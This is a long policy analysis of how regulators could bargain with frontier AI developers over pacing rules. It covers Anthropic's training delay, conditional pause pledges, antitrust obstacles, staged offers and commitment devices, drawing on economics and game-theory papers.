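Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine for a lie told in 2026 would be around $138 million. That would deter a lie worth $24 million if the Commission caught at least 18% of liars and always fined them the full amount, which it is unlikely to do. The maximum is growing quickly, because Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

These fines shouldn't discourage companies from signing the EU's Code of Practice, because companies that refuse to sign can be fined too. A coalition of companies can't fine companies that haven't joined it.

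The Commission can ask only about compliance with existing duties. It could find out what Meta spends on the tests that the Act requires, and use this to judge Meta's forecasts for a similar rule. But it can't ask whether Meta would accept a review every six months, and Meta may have no document that shows this.

### What Anthropic told investors about its delay

Investors who buy shares in a US public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Securities officials may also ask a company for evidence to support its claims before the offering, but they review documents and don't inspect laboratories.

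Anthropic described its training delay in the October prospectus, and Amodei described it again in his November essay, which mainly proposed legislation. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and Tech Trenches report the prospectus passage.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | "More than a month" | At least six weeks, from November to January |
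| Reason | To protect model weights and intellectual property from theft | To improve security around the weights, and to improve alignment |
| Possible cost | Delayed revenue, and falling behind competitors | "Substantial", because US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart |

The two accounts are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month and both include theft of the weights. Alignment (making a model act as people intend) appears as a reason only in the later account. Anthropic may have widened its plans in the five weeks between the accounts, or it may have chosen the reasons to suit each audience.

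The prospectus also helps to date the decision, which Anthropic had made by 26 October, before the training was due to start. If the start was planned for November, there was no training of this model to halt yet, although NDTV's headline described the decision as halting AI training.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. Moving the start "from November to January" could mean a delay of anywhere from 32 to 91 days.

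Securities law is a weak check on such dates because investors sue over losses. If Anthropic had always planned to start in January and falsely called that a delay, its shareholders would have had little loss to sue over.

A regulator should also be careful with what companies tell investors about costs. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, but they have little reason to sue one that lists too many. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, and an expert on public offerings says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Yeni Safak reported that Anthropic warned its safety measures "could slow our capability gains". The warning protects the company if that happens, but it includes no estimate of the slowdown that a regulator could use.

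In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in an interview with Fortune (2026). A developer could make its delays verifiable by filing the planned start of each training run with a regulator or an embedded evaluator months in advance. If delays earned it credit, it would have a reason to file early dates it never meant to keep. Companies in the British emissions auction benefited in a similar way from generous baselines, which let them collect money for cuts they had already made. An evaluator could look for false dates by comparing them with the computing power the company had reserved and the staff it had assigned, because those commitments would be expensive to fake.

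## What would developers accept if their rivals were bound too?

An evaluator can check how long a developer waited, but not how long it would have waited if its rivals had waited too. The answer to the second question depends on how much of what a developer loses by waiting is due to competition.

The imaginary company introduced earlier would accept a 40-day wait if the rule applied only to it, and an 80-day wait if the rule also covered its rivals. Suppose refusing the rule would cost it $40 million in legal fees and lost goodwill. Each day of waiting costs it $0.5 million in delayed research and another $0.5 million in lost business from customers who move to a rival with a newer model. At $1 million a day, it refuses any wait longer than 40 days. If the rule covers every rival, customers have no newer model to move to, so the daily cost falls to $0.5 million and the limit rises to 80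 days.

A rule that covers only some rivals may not raise the company's limit. If the company has two rivals and the rule covers one, the customers who leave could all go to the uncovered rival, and the limit would stay at 40 days. If half of those customers stayed instead, the limit would be about 53 days.

The limit can also rise because the rule hurts rivals more than it hurts the company. If the company gained $0.1 million a day from slower competitors, waiting would cost it only $0.4 million a day and it would accept 100 days. A regulator that heard "we would accept 100 days if everyone did" couldn't tell how much of the increase came from no longer falling behind rivals and how much from getting ahead of them.

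For some measures, a common rule might even lower the limit of what a developer would accept. Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. If a practice doesn't lose a company any customers, a rule that makes everyone adopt it removes the recruiting advantage and leaves only the cost.

### When is a promise enough?

As Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Amanda Askell and others have described the race between developers as a collective action problem. Every developer would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it does better by defecting.

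If a developer would rather race ahead once its rivals have slowed down, somebody has to enforce its promise to slow down too. But if it would rather join them and fears only slowing down alone, it mainly needs proof that they have slowed.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that makes a similar distinction. The preprint models two players in a race and finds four possible situations. The last column below is an inference from the newspaper's description.

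| Situation | What the players do | Would a conditional promise help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | They don't need one |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other won't | Yes, if each can check on the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard sprints | Only with enforcement, since the laggard gains by breaking it |
| Preemption | Both race | Probably not, unless something changes what they want |

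The situation depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. A regulator would have to judge these from the outside and could easily mistake Subversion for Trust, because a laggard that plans to sprint has good reason to say that it would pause if the leader did.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a different collective-action problem, between one company that supplies an AI model and several firms that build products on it. The supplier's safety work benefits all the firms, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the supplier doesn't collect the full value. Suppose an improvement costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of five firms. Together they would pay for it, because they would gain $15 million. But if the supplier can bargain for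 only half of each firm's gain, it collects $7.5 million and doesn't make the improvement.

This explains how a group can fail to buy safety it wants. It doesn't show that a frontier developer would accept a stricter rule if its rivals had to accept it too, because the model has only one supplier and leaves out catastrophic risks.

By contrast, Tsoy found that the firms that build on the model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents help each firm take business from the others. If they could agree on a common level, they might choose a lower one. So before helping competitors to coordinate, a regulator should find out whether competition lowers or raises their safety spending.

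### What Anthropic has said it would do alone and with others

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's rules for managing the dangers of its own models. Version 3.0, from early 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it wants the whole industry to do. Anthropic doesn't promise to take a measure alone if it is only on the industry list. A regulator could ask, for each of these measures, whether the obstacle is the cost itself or the lead that rivals would gain.

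In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that if developers could verify one another's compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did so too. According to Felstead, the essay proposed that several well-resourced developers in more than one country stop under the same conditions. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Scientific American found few specifics in the proposal beyond a loose comparison with nuclear missile treaties.

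The June sentence is a forecast of what Anthropic would do. If the condition were met and the company carried on, it could say its forecast had been wrong, which is less embarrassing than breaking a promise.

Amodei's first pacing essay, published on 12 September, relied more on law. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he wrote that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective method because it also covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. He also proposed an agreement with China that could start with a ban on AI-made biological weapons and go as far as a full pause.

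Sam Altman replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators, the one step Anthropic was already taking alone. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law before addressing safety.

Regulators learned from the matching pledge that both companies could accept evaluators on some terms. They learned much less from Altman's agreement about pace, because he didn't specify a number of days or any other limit.

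In October, a leaked draft bill showed in more detail what Anthropic would accept. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the 37-page draft, which the company had been pitching in Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation. Two days after the full text surfaced, or perhaps two days after the first report of it, an Anthropic policy staffer said the company would change the language on state rules.

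Six weeks later, Amodei asked for more in his second essay. He wanted the government to be able to block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, and federal law to let states go further in most areas. Both versions would have covered rivals, so the conditional limit can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have drafted the bill around what it thought Congress would pass. Between the two documents, Democrats won the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Or the company may have wanted a weaker law than its chief executive was willing to defend in public. A regulator that had read only one of the documents would have misjudged the company's position.

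Taken together, Anthropic's statements suggest that it would accept more as more of its rivals did the same.

| Who else would have to act | What Anthropic has said |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | It will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Companies at or near the US frontier, under a law | They should all wait 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this |
| Leading developers in several countries, verifiably | It expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause |

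The legal wait is four to six times as long as the voluntary one. That ratio is a poor measure of how much competition matters to Anthropic, because the company might accept a wait of more than 14 days even if its rivals didn't have to wait. The bottom row is also doubtful, because some of Amodei's objections to a pause would remain even if everyone joined it.

### Which requirement should a conditional offer contain?

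The requirement that burdens a developer most may not be the one that slows dangerous AI most. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project:

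| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The company continues its research during a training delay, whereas a waiting period stops it from using its best new model in that research.

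These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume it applies to every small improvement from January 2027, while Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. But if the comparison is roughly right, a regulator that can get only one conditional promise should ask for the waiting period.

### OpenAI's essay of the same day

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's essay doesn't mention Amodei or Anthropic, but it describes the problem that conditional pledges are meant to solve. The company says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't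 fall behind.

The essay proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

It doesn't say where the thresholds should be or what OpenAI would do if its rivals agreed to them, so it isn't yet a conditional pledge. The September pause is better evidence because it shows that OpenAI would stop some work for a time without waiting for anyone.

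Even if both companies turned their essays into pledges, the pledges might not trigger each other. If Anthropic promised to wait 60 days when OpenAI did, and OpenAI promised to stop at a certain perplexity when Anthropic did, neither condition would be met. A regulator would first have to give both companies the same text to agree to. Capability thresholds are the obvious place to start, since Amodei also wants an agency to be able to block models that cross a threshold without matching safeguards.

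### Does a conditional promise cost anything?

In June, the blogger at Tech Trenches called Anthropic's statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the statement was a genuine call to slow down.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, and the company thinks there is a 1% chance that all its rivals will join. Promising to pause if they do then costs it $50 million on average. If the boost to its reputation is worth $100 million, the company will make the promise even though it doesn't want to pause. A company that would welcome a joint pause will make the same promise, so the regulator can't tell the two companies apart.

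The promise becomes informative when the condition is likely to be met. At a 50% chance, the promise costs $2.5 billion on average, so a company that only wanted the reputation wouldn't make it. In this example, the reputation is worth the cost only if the chance of having to pause is below 2%.

A regulator could therefore ask the company to narrow its condition from "if all developers in the world stop", which almost certainly won't be met, to one that might be, such as "if these four companies stop, and an auditor confirms it". A company may have good reasons to keep adding names to the list, but each addition makes it less likely that the company will have to act on its promise.

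The chance can also change, because if each developer is waiting for someone else to commit, one promise makes the next more likely. But developers must be able to tell whether the condition for their own promise has been met. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. From the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

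Lifland suggests that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, before negotiating with China, partly to show that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would delay American research whatever China did, so it is harder to fake than a promise. A single company could do something similar by delaying its next model by 60 days and announcing that it would extend the delay only if named rivals also paused.

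Anthropic has some record of holding back without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wrote in October that the company had delayed its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. This is the company's own account, given months later, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay it would have needed anyway.

### Five developers and one false answer

A promise can also fail because of the order in which companies join. Suppose five developers are considering the same safety rule, and each will join if enough others do. One of them, D, exaggerates how many others it needs, perhaps because it hopes for a weaker rule.

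| Developer | Others it needs | Others it says it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

If the developers join one at a time, A joins first, then B, then C. D now has the three partners it needs, but it has claimed to need four, so it stays out. E also stays out, because it does need four. The agreement stops at three members, and someone will probably suggest softening the rule to bring in D.

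A regulator could instead collect all the statements first and bind the largest group in which everyone's condition holds. To find that group, it starts with all five developers and repeatedly removes any that don't have enough partners, until everyone left has enough. Here each developer starts with four partners, which is enough for all of them, so the rule binds all five and D's exaggeration doesn't change the outcome.

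There is always a single largest group that satisfies all its members, as long as extra members never make a developer less willing to join. If two groups each satisfy all their members, combining them leaves every member with at least as many partners as before, so the combined group satisfies them too. There might not be a single largest group if a developer said it would join only if a certain rival stayed out.

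D's exaggeration can still matter if someone else refuses. Suppose E won't join on any terms. If D tells the truth, A, B, C and D are all satisfied, and the rule binds all four. If D says it needs four others, the regulator has to remove D as well, and the rule binds only A, B and C. D would have preferred to be the fourth member, so exaggerating has left it worse off. As long as the rule is fixed, D never does better by overstating the number of others it needs.

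The procedure secures the agreement, but the regulator learns only that D can accept the rule when four others do, not that three would have been enough. The procedure also can't force anyone to join. If D said that it would never join, E would drop out too, leaving three developers. But D would then have refused openly and couldn't blame a shortage of partners.

### Pledges about how much, as well as whether

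Developers could also make the strictness of their own rule depend on what others accept. Suppose one developer promises to wait as long as its rival does, up to 60 days, and the rival promises the same up to 80 days. Both keep their promises if they each wait 60 days, but also if neither waits at all. Two sincere companies could therefore do nothing and blame each other for not starting. To prevent this, the agreement has to say that the longest wait consistent with both promises is binding.

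With more developers, the gain can be large. Suppose three developers would accept at most 10, 20 and 30 days alone, but 50, 70 and 90 if everyone had the same rule. Conditional pledges would raise the longest common rule that all three accept from 10 days to 50.

But the regulator has to learn about that limit of 50, and developers still have reasons to refuse strategically when their pledges are conditional. The developer with a conditional limit of 50 may say 30, because it prefers a shorter wait even when its rivals wait too. If every developer has to join, that one answer lowers the rule for all three. A regulator could weaken this veto by letting the rule take effect once developers with, for example, 80% of the industry's computing power had joined. The members would then have to accept that a developer outside the agreement could overtake them.

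The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a pledge with a threshold of this kind. Member states promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members have a majority of all electors. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig et al., 2023) takes the compact as a model for climate agreements in which each country's commitment depends on what the others commit to. A state or country can join such an agreement early without having to act alone, so early membership is weak evidence that it would accept the obligation once it applied.

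*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports a laboratory test of a yes-or-no version. Participants could offer to contribute to a common project if at least a certain number of people did. They contributed more than participants who had to decide unconditionally. They could adjust their offers over repeated rounds, whereas a developer that has released a model can't take it back and try another offer.

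Penalties matter as well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) modelled a race in which developers could choose whether to commit to acting safely, and faced sanctions if they broke that commitment. In the model, punishing every risky choice could do harm by discouraging risks worth taking. Voluntary commitments with sanctions avoided this and led to socially beneficial outcomes in the short races studied. Neither Anthropic's June statement nor OpenAI's November essay includes a sanction.

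Researchers could make conditional pledges too. For example, 200 of them could promise to refuse a certain kind of work once all 200 had signed. A company can usually replace one researcher, such as the one who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about AI's dangers, but it would find 200 much harder to replace. Such a pledge could also change the company's acceptance limit, because losing those researchers might harm the company more than complying with the rule.

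### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific condition in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and the other developers would be notified so that they could pause work on similar models. Developers would resume work once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

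If a failed test also paused rivals' similar models, a developer would have less to lose by reporting a bad result. But a developer that was behind might be tempted to fail on purpose to hold up the leader. Someone independent would have to confirm the failure and decide which other models were similar enough to pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead explains how American competition law, or antitrust law, might treat them.

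| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each company deciding for itself | Low |
| Agreement | A promise among the companies | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but still present |
| Legal duty | A law | Largely gone |

The versions also differ in what a regulator would learn. Voluntary pausing shows what each company will do without a guarantee about its rivals. A law covers everyone, so companies don't have to reveal what they would have accepted. The agreement and the shared auditor carry the most legal risk, but they would reveal the most about conditional limits, because companies would have to accept or reject terms that also bound their competitors.

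### Could developers legally agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would agree not to develop or release products.

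Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An engineers' association once argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause over catastrophic risks. But a company that relied on this could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages. State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials chose not to.

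The law also discourages the features that would make a conditional promise believable, because verification, duties to notify rivals and penalties for defecting all help to prove that an agreement exists. A vague statement such as Anthropic's in June is legally safer, so a regulator shouldn't take vagueness alone as a sign of bad faith.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Both positions make sense, because a company can slow down by itself without an exemption but can't safely promise its rivals that it will.

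The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel that would benefit Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of new ones. Tech Trenches makes a similar point about cost, since a company that has just raised money in an $81 billion share offering can afford testing and waiting periods more easily than a lab still trying to reach the frontier. Another danger, based on Tsoy's result, is that competitors allowed to coordinate on safety may agree to less of it. A waiver could limit this danger by covering only agreements that set a minimum level of safety and leave each company free to do more. It could also require the companies to negotiate through a regulator, which would keep them from discussing prices and customers.

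A regulator could reduce the exchange of sensitive information by collecting each developer's conditions in confidence and announcing only who had joined. That alone probably wouldn't remove the legal risk. The shared auditor also limits direct contact between the companies, but Felstead thinks the arrangement still works like a joint restraint, because one company's failed test stops another company's work.

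He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. But developers would then have no pledges to make, and whatever they told Congress beforehand about their limits would again be cheap talk. Congress could instead authorise a regulator to collect conditional pledges and enforce the result. How well that protected the companies would probably depend on how much the statute left them to decide among themselves.

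## How fast should a regulator concede, and when should it stop?

After a developer refuses, a regulator can soften its offer or hold firm. In the two-round example, the regulator did best by holding firm with a single binding demand of 100 units, which yielded 50 on average.

That ranking depends on how common low-cost developers are. If only 30% of developers have low costs, a binding demand of 100 yields 30 units on average, and the regulator does better by asking everyone for 40.

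The example also counted a refusal as zero, because a developer without an agreement couldn't operate. Under a voluntary code, a developer that refuses can still operate, and the public bears the risk. If each refusal does as much harm as losing 20 units, the average from a binding demand of 100 falls from 50 to 40, the same as asking everyone for 40. If refusals do more harm, asking for 40 is better.

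A final offer also leaves no room to correct a mistake. If the low-cost developer's limit were really 95 units, a binding demand of 100 would get nothing from anyone. A binding demand of 90 would allow for that error, but it would average 45 units instead of 50.

If developers respond truthfully, each extra offer helps, but by less than the one before. Suppose a developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 days, and the regulator lowers its offer in equal steps, such as from 75 to 50 to 25 days.

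| Number of offers | Average wait in days | Average if each extra round costs 10% of the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 35.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 36.2 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 36.5 |
| 6 | 42.9 | 36.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third offers. Even those may not be worth making if developers are strategic, because a developer that expects another concession has a reason to refuse the current offer. A regulator should therefore fix the number of offers before it starts, and not add another because a developer refused the last one.

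### What makes a final offer believable?

A regulator needs to do more than call an offer final, because it will be tempted to make another one after a refusal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that negotiators can gain by visibly giving up their power to retreat, for example by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. A legislature could take that power away from the regulator by setting a minimum wait of 60 days and letting it negotiate only over longer waits. Developers would then gain nothing by holding out for a 40-day wait in talks with the regulator, though they might lobby the legislature instead.

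A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. The EU's AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code of Practice. The final text came out in July, and companies lost nothing from the delay.

The Act also had a default rule that let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. But the Act did not require this, so a company hoping the talks would fail had to guess what the Commission would do.

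The US Congress set a stricter default for hazardous waste in 1984. If the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't set treatment standards for a listed waste by May 1990, a ban on land disposal of that waste would take effect automatically. Companies that relied on land disposal therefore had a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

An AI law could similarly impose a 90-day wait from a fixed date unless the regulator and the developer had agreed on another package. The default has to be acceptable to the public, because it will sometimes apply. If it is so severe that nobody expects lawmakers to let it take effect, developers will wait for them to repeal it.

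### When small steps are safer

Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, studied talks that either side can leave at any time. They found that both sides have to concede gradually if each concession improves what the other side would get should the talks end, and if ending the talks wastes some of what an agreement would have brought.

Suppose that if talks fail, a court sets the requirement halfway between the last two positions, and that going to court costs each side the equivalent of 10 units. If the regulator demands 90 units and the developer offers 20, the court would choose 55. With legal costs, that outcome would be as bad for the developer as accepting 65. Both sides would rather settle at 55 and avoid those costs.

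If the regulator now drops to 60 in the hope of a quick deal, the court would choose 40. Going to court would then be only as bad for the developer as accepting 50 units, so it would refuse 60 and even 55. In this example, any single concession of more than 20 units by the regulator makes court more attractive to the developer than settling at 55. If both sides move five units at a time, the midpoint stays at 55 and neither gains by going to court.

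AI legislation may well work like this, because lawmakers who have publicly offered a light bill will find it hard to return to a strict one. But if a statute sets the default regardless of what the parties have offered, the regulator can make a large concession without weakening its position. Keeping offers confidential would also help. Courts often refuse to admit settlement offers as evidence, partly because people would otherwise be afraid to make them.

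The American psychologist Charles Osgood recommended small steps for a different reason in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce tension without waiting for a treaty. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other to respond. It would keep enough weapons to defend itself, and make larger concessions if the other side reciprocated. Osgood assumed that both sides wanted less tension and that distrust was preventing it.

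Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models that distrust. A side that plans to exploit the other might also make a small concession to look trustworthy. A concession therefore reassures only if it gives up more than an exploiter would be willing to, but not so much that a sincere side would be afraid to make it.

Suppose a developer that plans to break a joint pause expects to gain $20 million from its rivals' trust, while a sincere developer values the pause at $60 million. Either developer would make a concession that cost $5 million, so the rivals would learn nothing from it. Only the sincere developer would make one that cost $30 million.

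Osgood and Kydd addressed distrust, whereas the low-cost developer in the two-round example is hiding its costs. Small concessions to that developer reward it for waiting. But when two developers would both slow down if they trusted each other, small steps may be the only way to begin.

A regulator can also raise its demands in steps. *One Step at a Time* (2020) reports a laboratory game in which a group succeeded only if every member contributed. Groups whose required contribution rose gradually coordinated better on large contributions than groups that started high or jumped there from a low level. This is encouraging for a coalition that begins with a 14-day wait and hopes to reach 60 days. But the players weren't hiding different costs from an authority that could use their answers against them.

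### Promising not to tighten

Regulators can limit the ratchet effect by fixing review dates in advance. British regulators have done this since the 1980s for privatised utilities. They cap prices for several years, often five, and a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next review. Under a five-year cap, a company keeps a saving made in the first year for five years but one made in the last year for only one, so it has a reason to postpone savings as a review approaches. An AI developer might likewise wait until just after a review to introduce a cheaper way of monitoring its models.

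A regulator can also promise not to respond to low-cost compliance by tightening a rule. The table shows how many units the low-cost developer in the earlier two-year example would carry out each year, with and without this promise. Each second-year unit counts 0.9 times as much as a first-year unit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total value if risk stays the same | Total value if risk doubles in year 2 |
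| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the promise | 71.6 | 71.6 | 136 | 200 |
| Without it | 46 | 100 | 136 | 226 |

If the risk stays constant, the promise brings the safety measures forward without adding to their total value. If the risk doubles, so that each second-year unit is worth twice as much, the regulator loses about 26 units by making the promise. This comparison favors the regulator that makes no promise, because it assumes that the low-cost developer still reveals its low costs in the first year. Laffont and Tirole's work suggests that many firms wouldn't.

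The exception for new dangers suggested earlier would reduce the loss, but somebody has to decide what counts as a new danger.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a similar problem between states, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government can make a promise more believable by creating a penalty for breaking it, for example by publicly staking its reputation on keeping it. But if AI greatly increases what the government could gain by breaking its word, a penalty that looks large today may no longer deter it. New leaders may also want different things.

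An AI regulator's promise has both weaknesses. Suppose a contract required the government to pay a developer $100 million if the regulator tightened a rule early. That might stop a regulator with a minor worry, but it wouldn't stop one that feared a catastrophe, and the public wouldn't want it to.

### A limit that ignores the developer's confidence

A developer may also ask for a looser rule because its own research has convinced it that the technology is safe. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that works best in the worst case when the developer learns privately about possible harm and the regulator doesn't know how much there is to learn.

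The proposed policy charges the developer a fixed fee for taking part and sets a hard quota on development, with no extra charge for development below the quota. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by developing up to the quota if it learned nothing on the way. Because the fee doesn't depend on how much it develops, the developer has no added reason to ignore bad news or to stop too early. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, because in the model the developer always wants at least as much development as the regulator does.

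The quota protects against a developer that is just optimistic enough to continue. Suppose each unit of development brings a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. A developer that thinks the technology is 51% likely to be safe expects to gain 0.02 per unit, so it never wants to stop. But if the technology is harmful, society also loses 0.01 times the square of the number of units. At 100 units, the developer expects to gain 2 while society expects to lose 47. At 1,000 units, the developer expects to gain 20 while society expects to lose 4,880.

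The worst case for a regulator without a quota is a technology whose harms are rare and extreme. Each month without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, so it keeps developing. A tax that rises in proportion to development doesn't solve this, although one that rises steeply enough can.

When Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow the regulator to learn, the best quota changes only with the regulator's own beliefs. For AI, this suggests that a regulator could raise a limit on training after its own tests or an outside evaluator's, but shouldn't raise it because the developer reports growing confidence.

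The drawback of this caution is that the quota also stops a developer with excellent private evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell it apart from one that is barely optimistic. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the danger that a rival overtakes that developer. The model also requires a measure of development that the regulator can observe, such as the computing power used in training.

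### How a weak rule can make things worse

In the supply-chain model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak opening rule can do harm if it applies only to the specialist, which adapts an AI system built by the generalist. The generalist first decides how much to spend on the system's safety, and the specialist can then make it safer still. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and the regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

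In the paper's simplest example, the final level of safety without regulation is 0.50, and each company contributes half. If the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the generalist can spend less and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The next table assumes that they split the revenue equally under every rule. The row for 0.38 applies the paper's formulas to a weaker minimum.

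| Minimum | Safety from the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist alone | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist alone | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, and a lower minimum has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or higher can't backfire, because the product's safety would be 0.5 without regulation and the specialist must reach at least that level to sell it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires under any revenue split that gives each company a share. The proof assumes that each company's costs rise with the square of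 the safety it adds.

The regulator in this model announces one rule and never revises it, so any lesson about staged offers has to be inferred. A weak proposal that never takes effect gives the generalist no reason to cut its spending, but a weak temporary rule could, if it binds only the companies that use AI models.

The result matters for which concessions a regulator makes. If frontier developers resist a rule and the regulator exempts them but keeps a weak standard for the hospitals and banks that use their models, safety could end up lower than with no rule. The regulator would avoid this by relaxing the requirements for both groups while keeping each group's requirements above its current practice. The result doesn't count against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which apply to the large developers themselves.

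### Who pays while the talks go on?

Delay cost the developer money in the two-round example, but frontier developers usually keep operating during talks about a new rule. Suppose permission is worth $40 million a year and the regulator wants 90 units from the low-cost developer, which would cost the developer $36 million a year. Each month of talks without a rule then saves the developer $3 million.

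An interim rule changes this incentive.

| Rule during the talks | Effect of a month's delay on the low-cost developer |
| --- | --- |
| None | Saves $3 million |
| 40 units | Saves about $1.7 million |
| 100 units | Costs about $0.3 million |

Under an interim rule of 100 units, the low-cost developer wants to settle quickly, but the high-cost developer would have to stop operating because the rule would cost it $100 million a year. A regulator that can't tell the two apart might choose an interim rule of 40 units and set a short deadline for the talks. It could also backdate the final rule, so that a developer has to make up the safety work it postponed.

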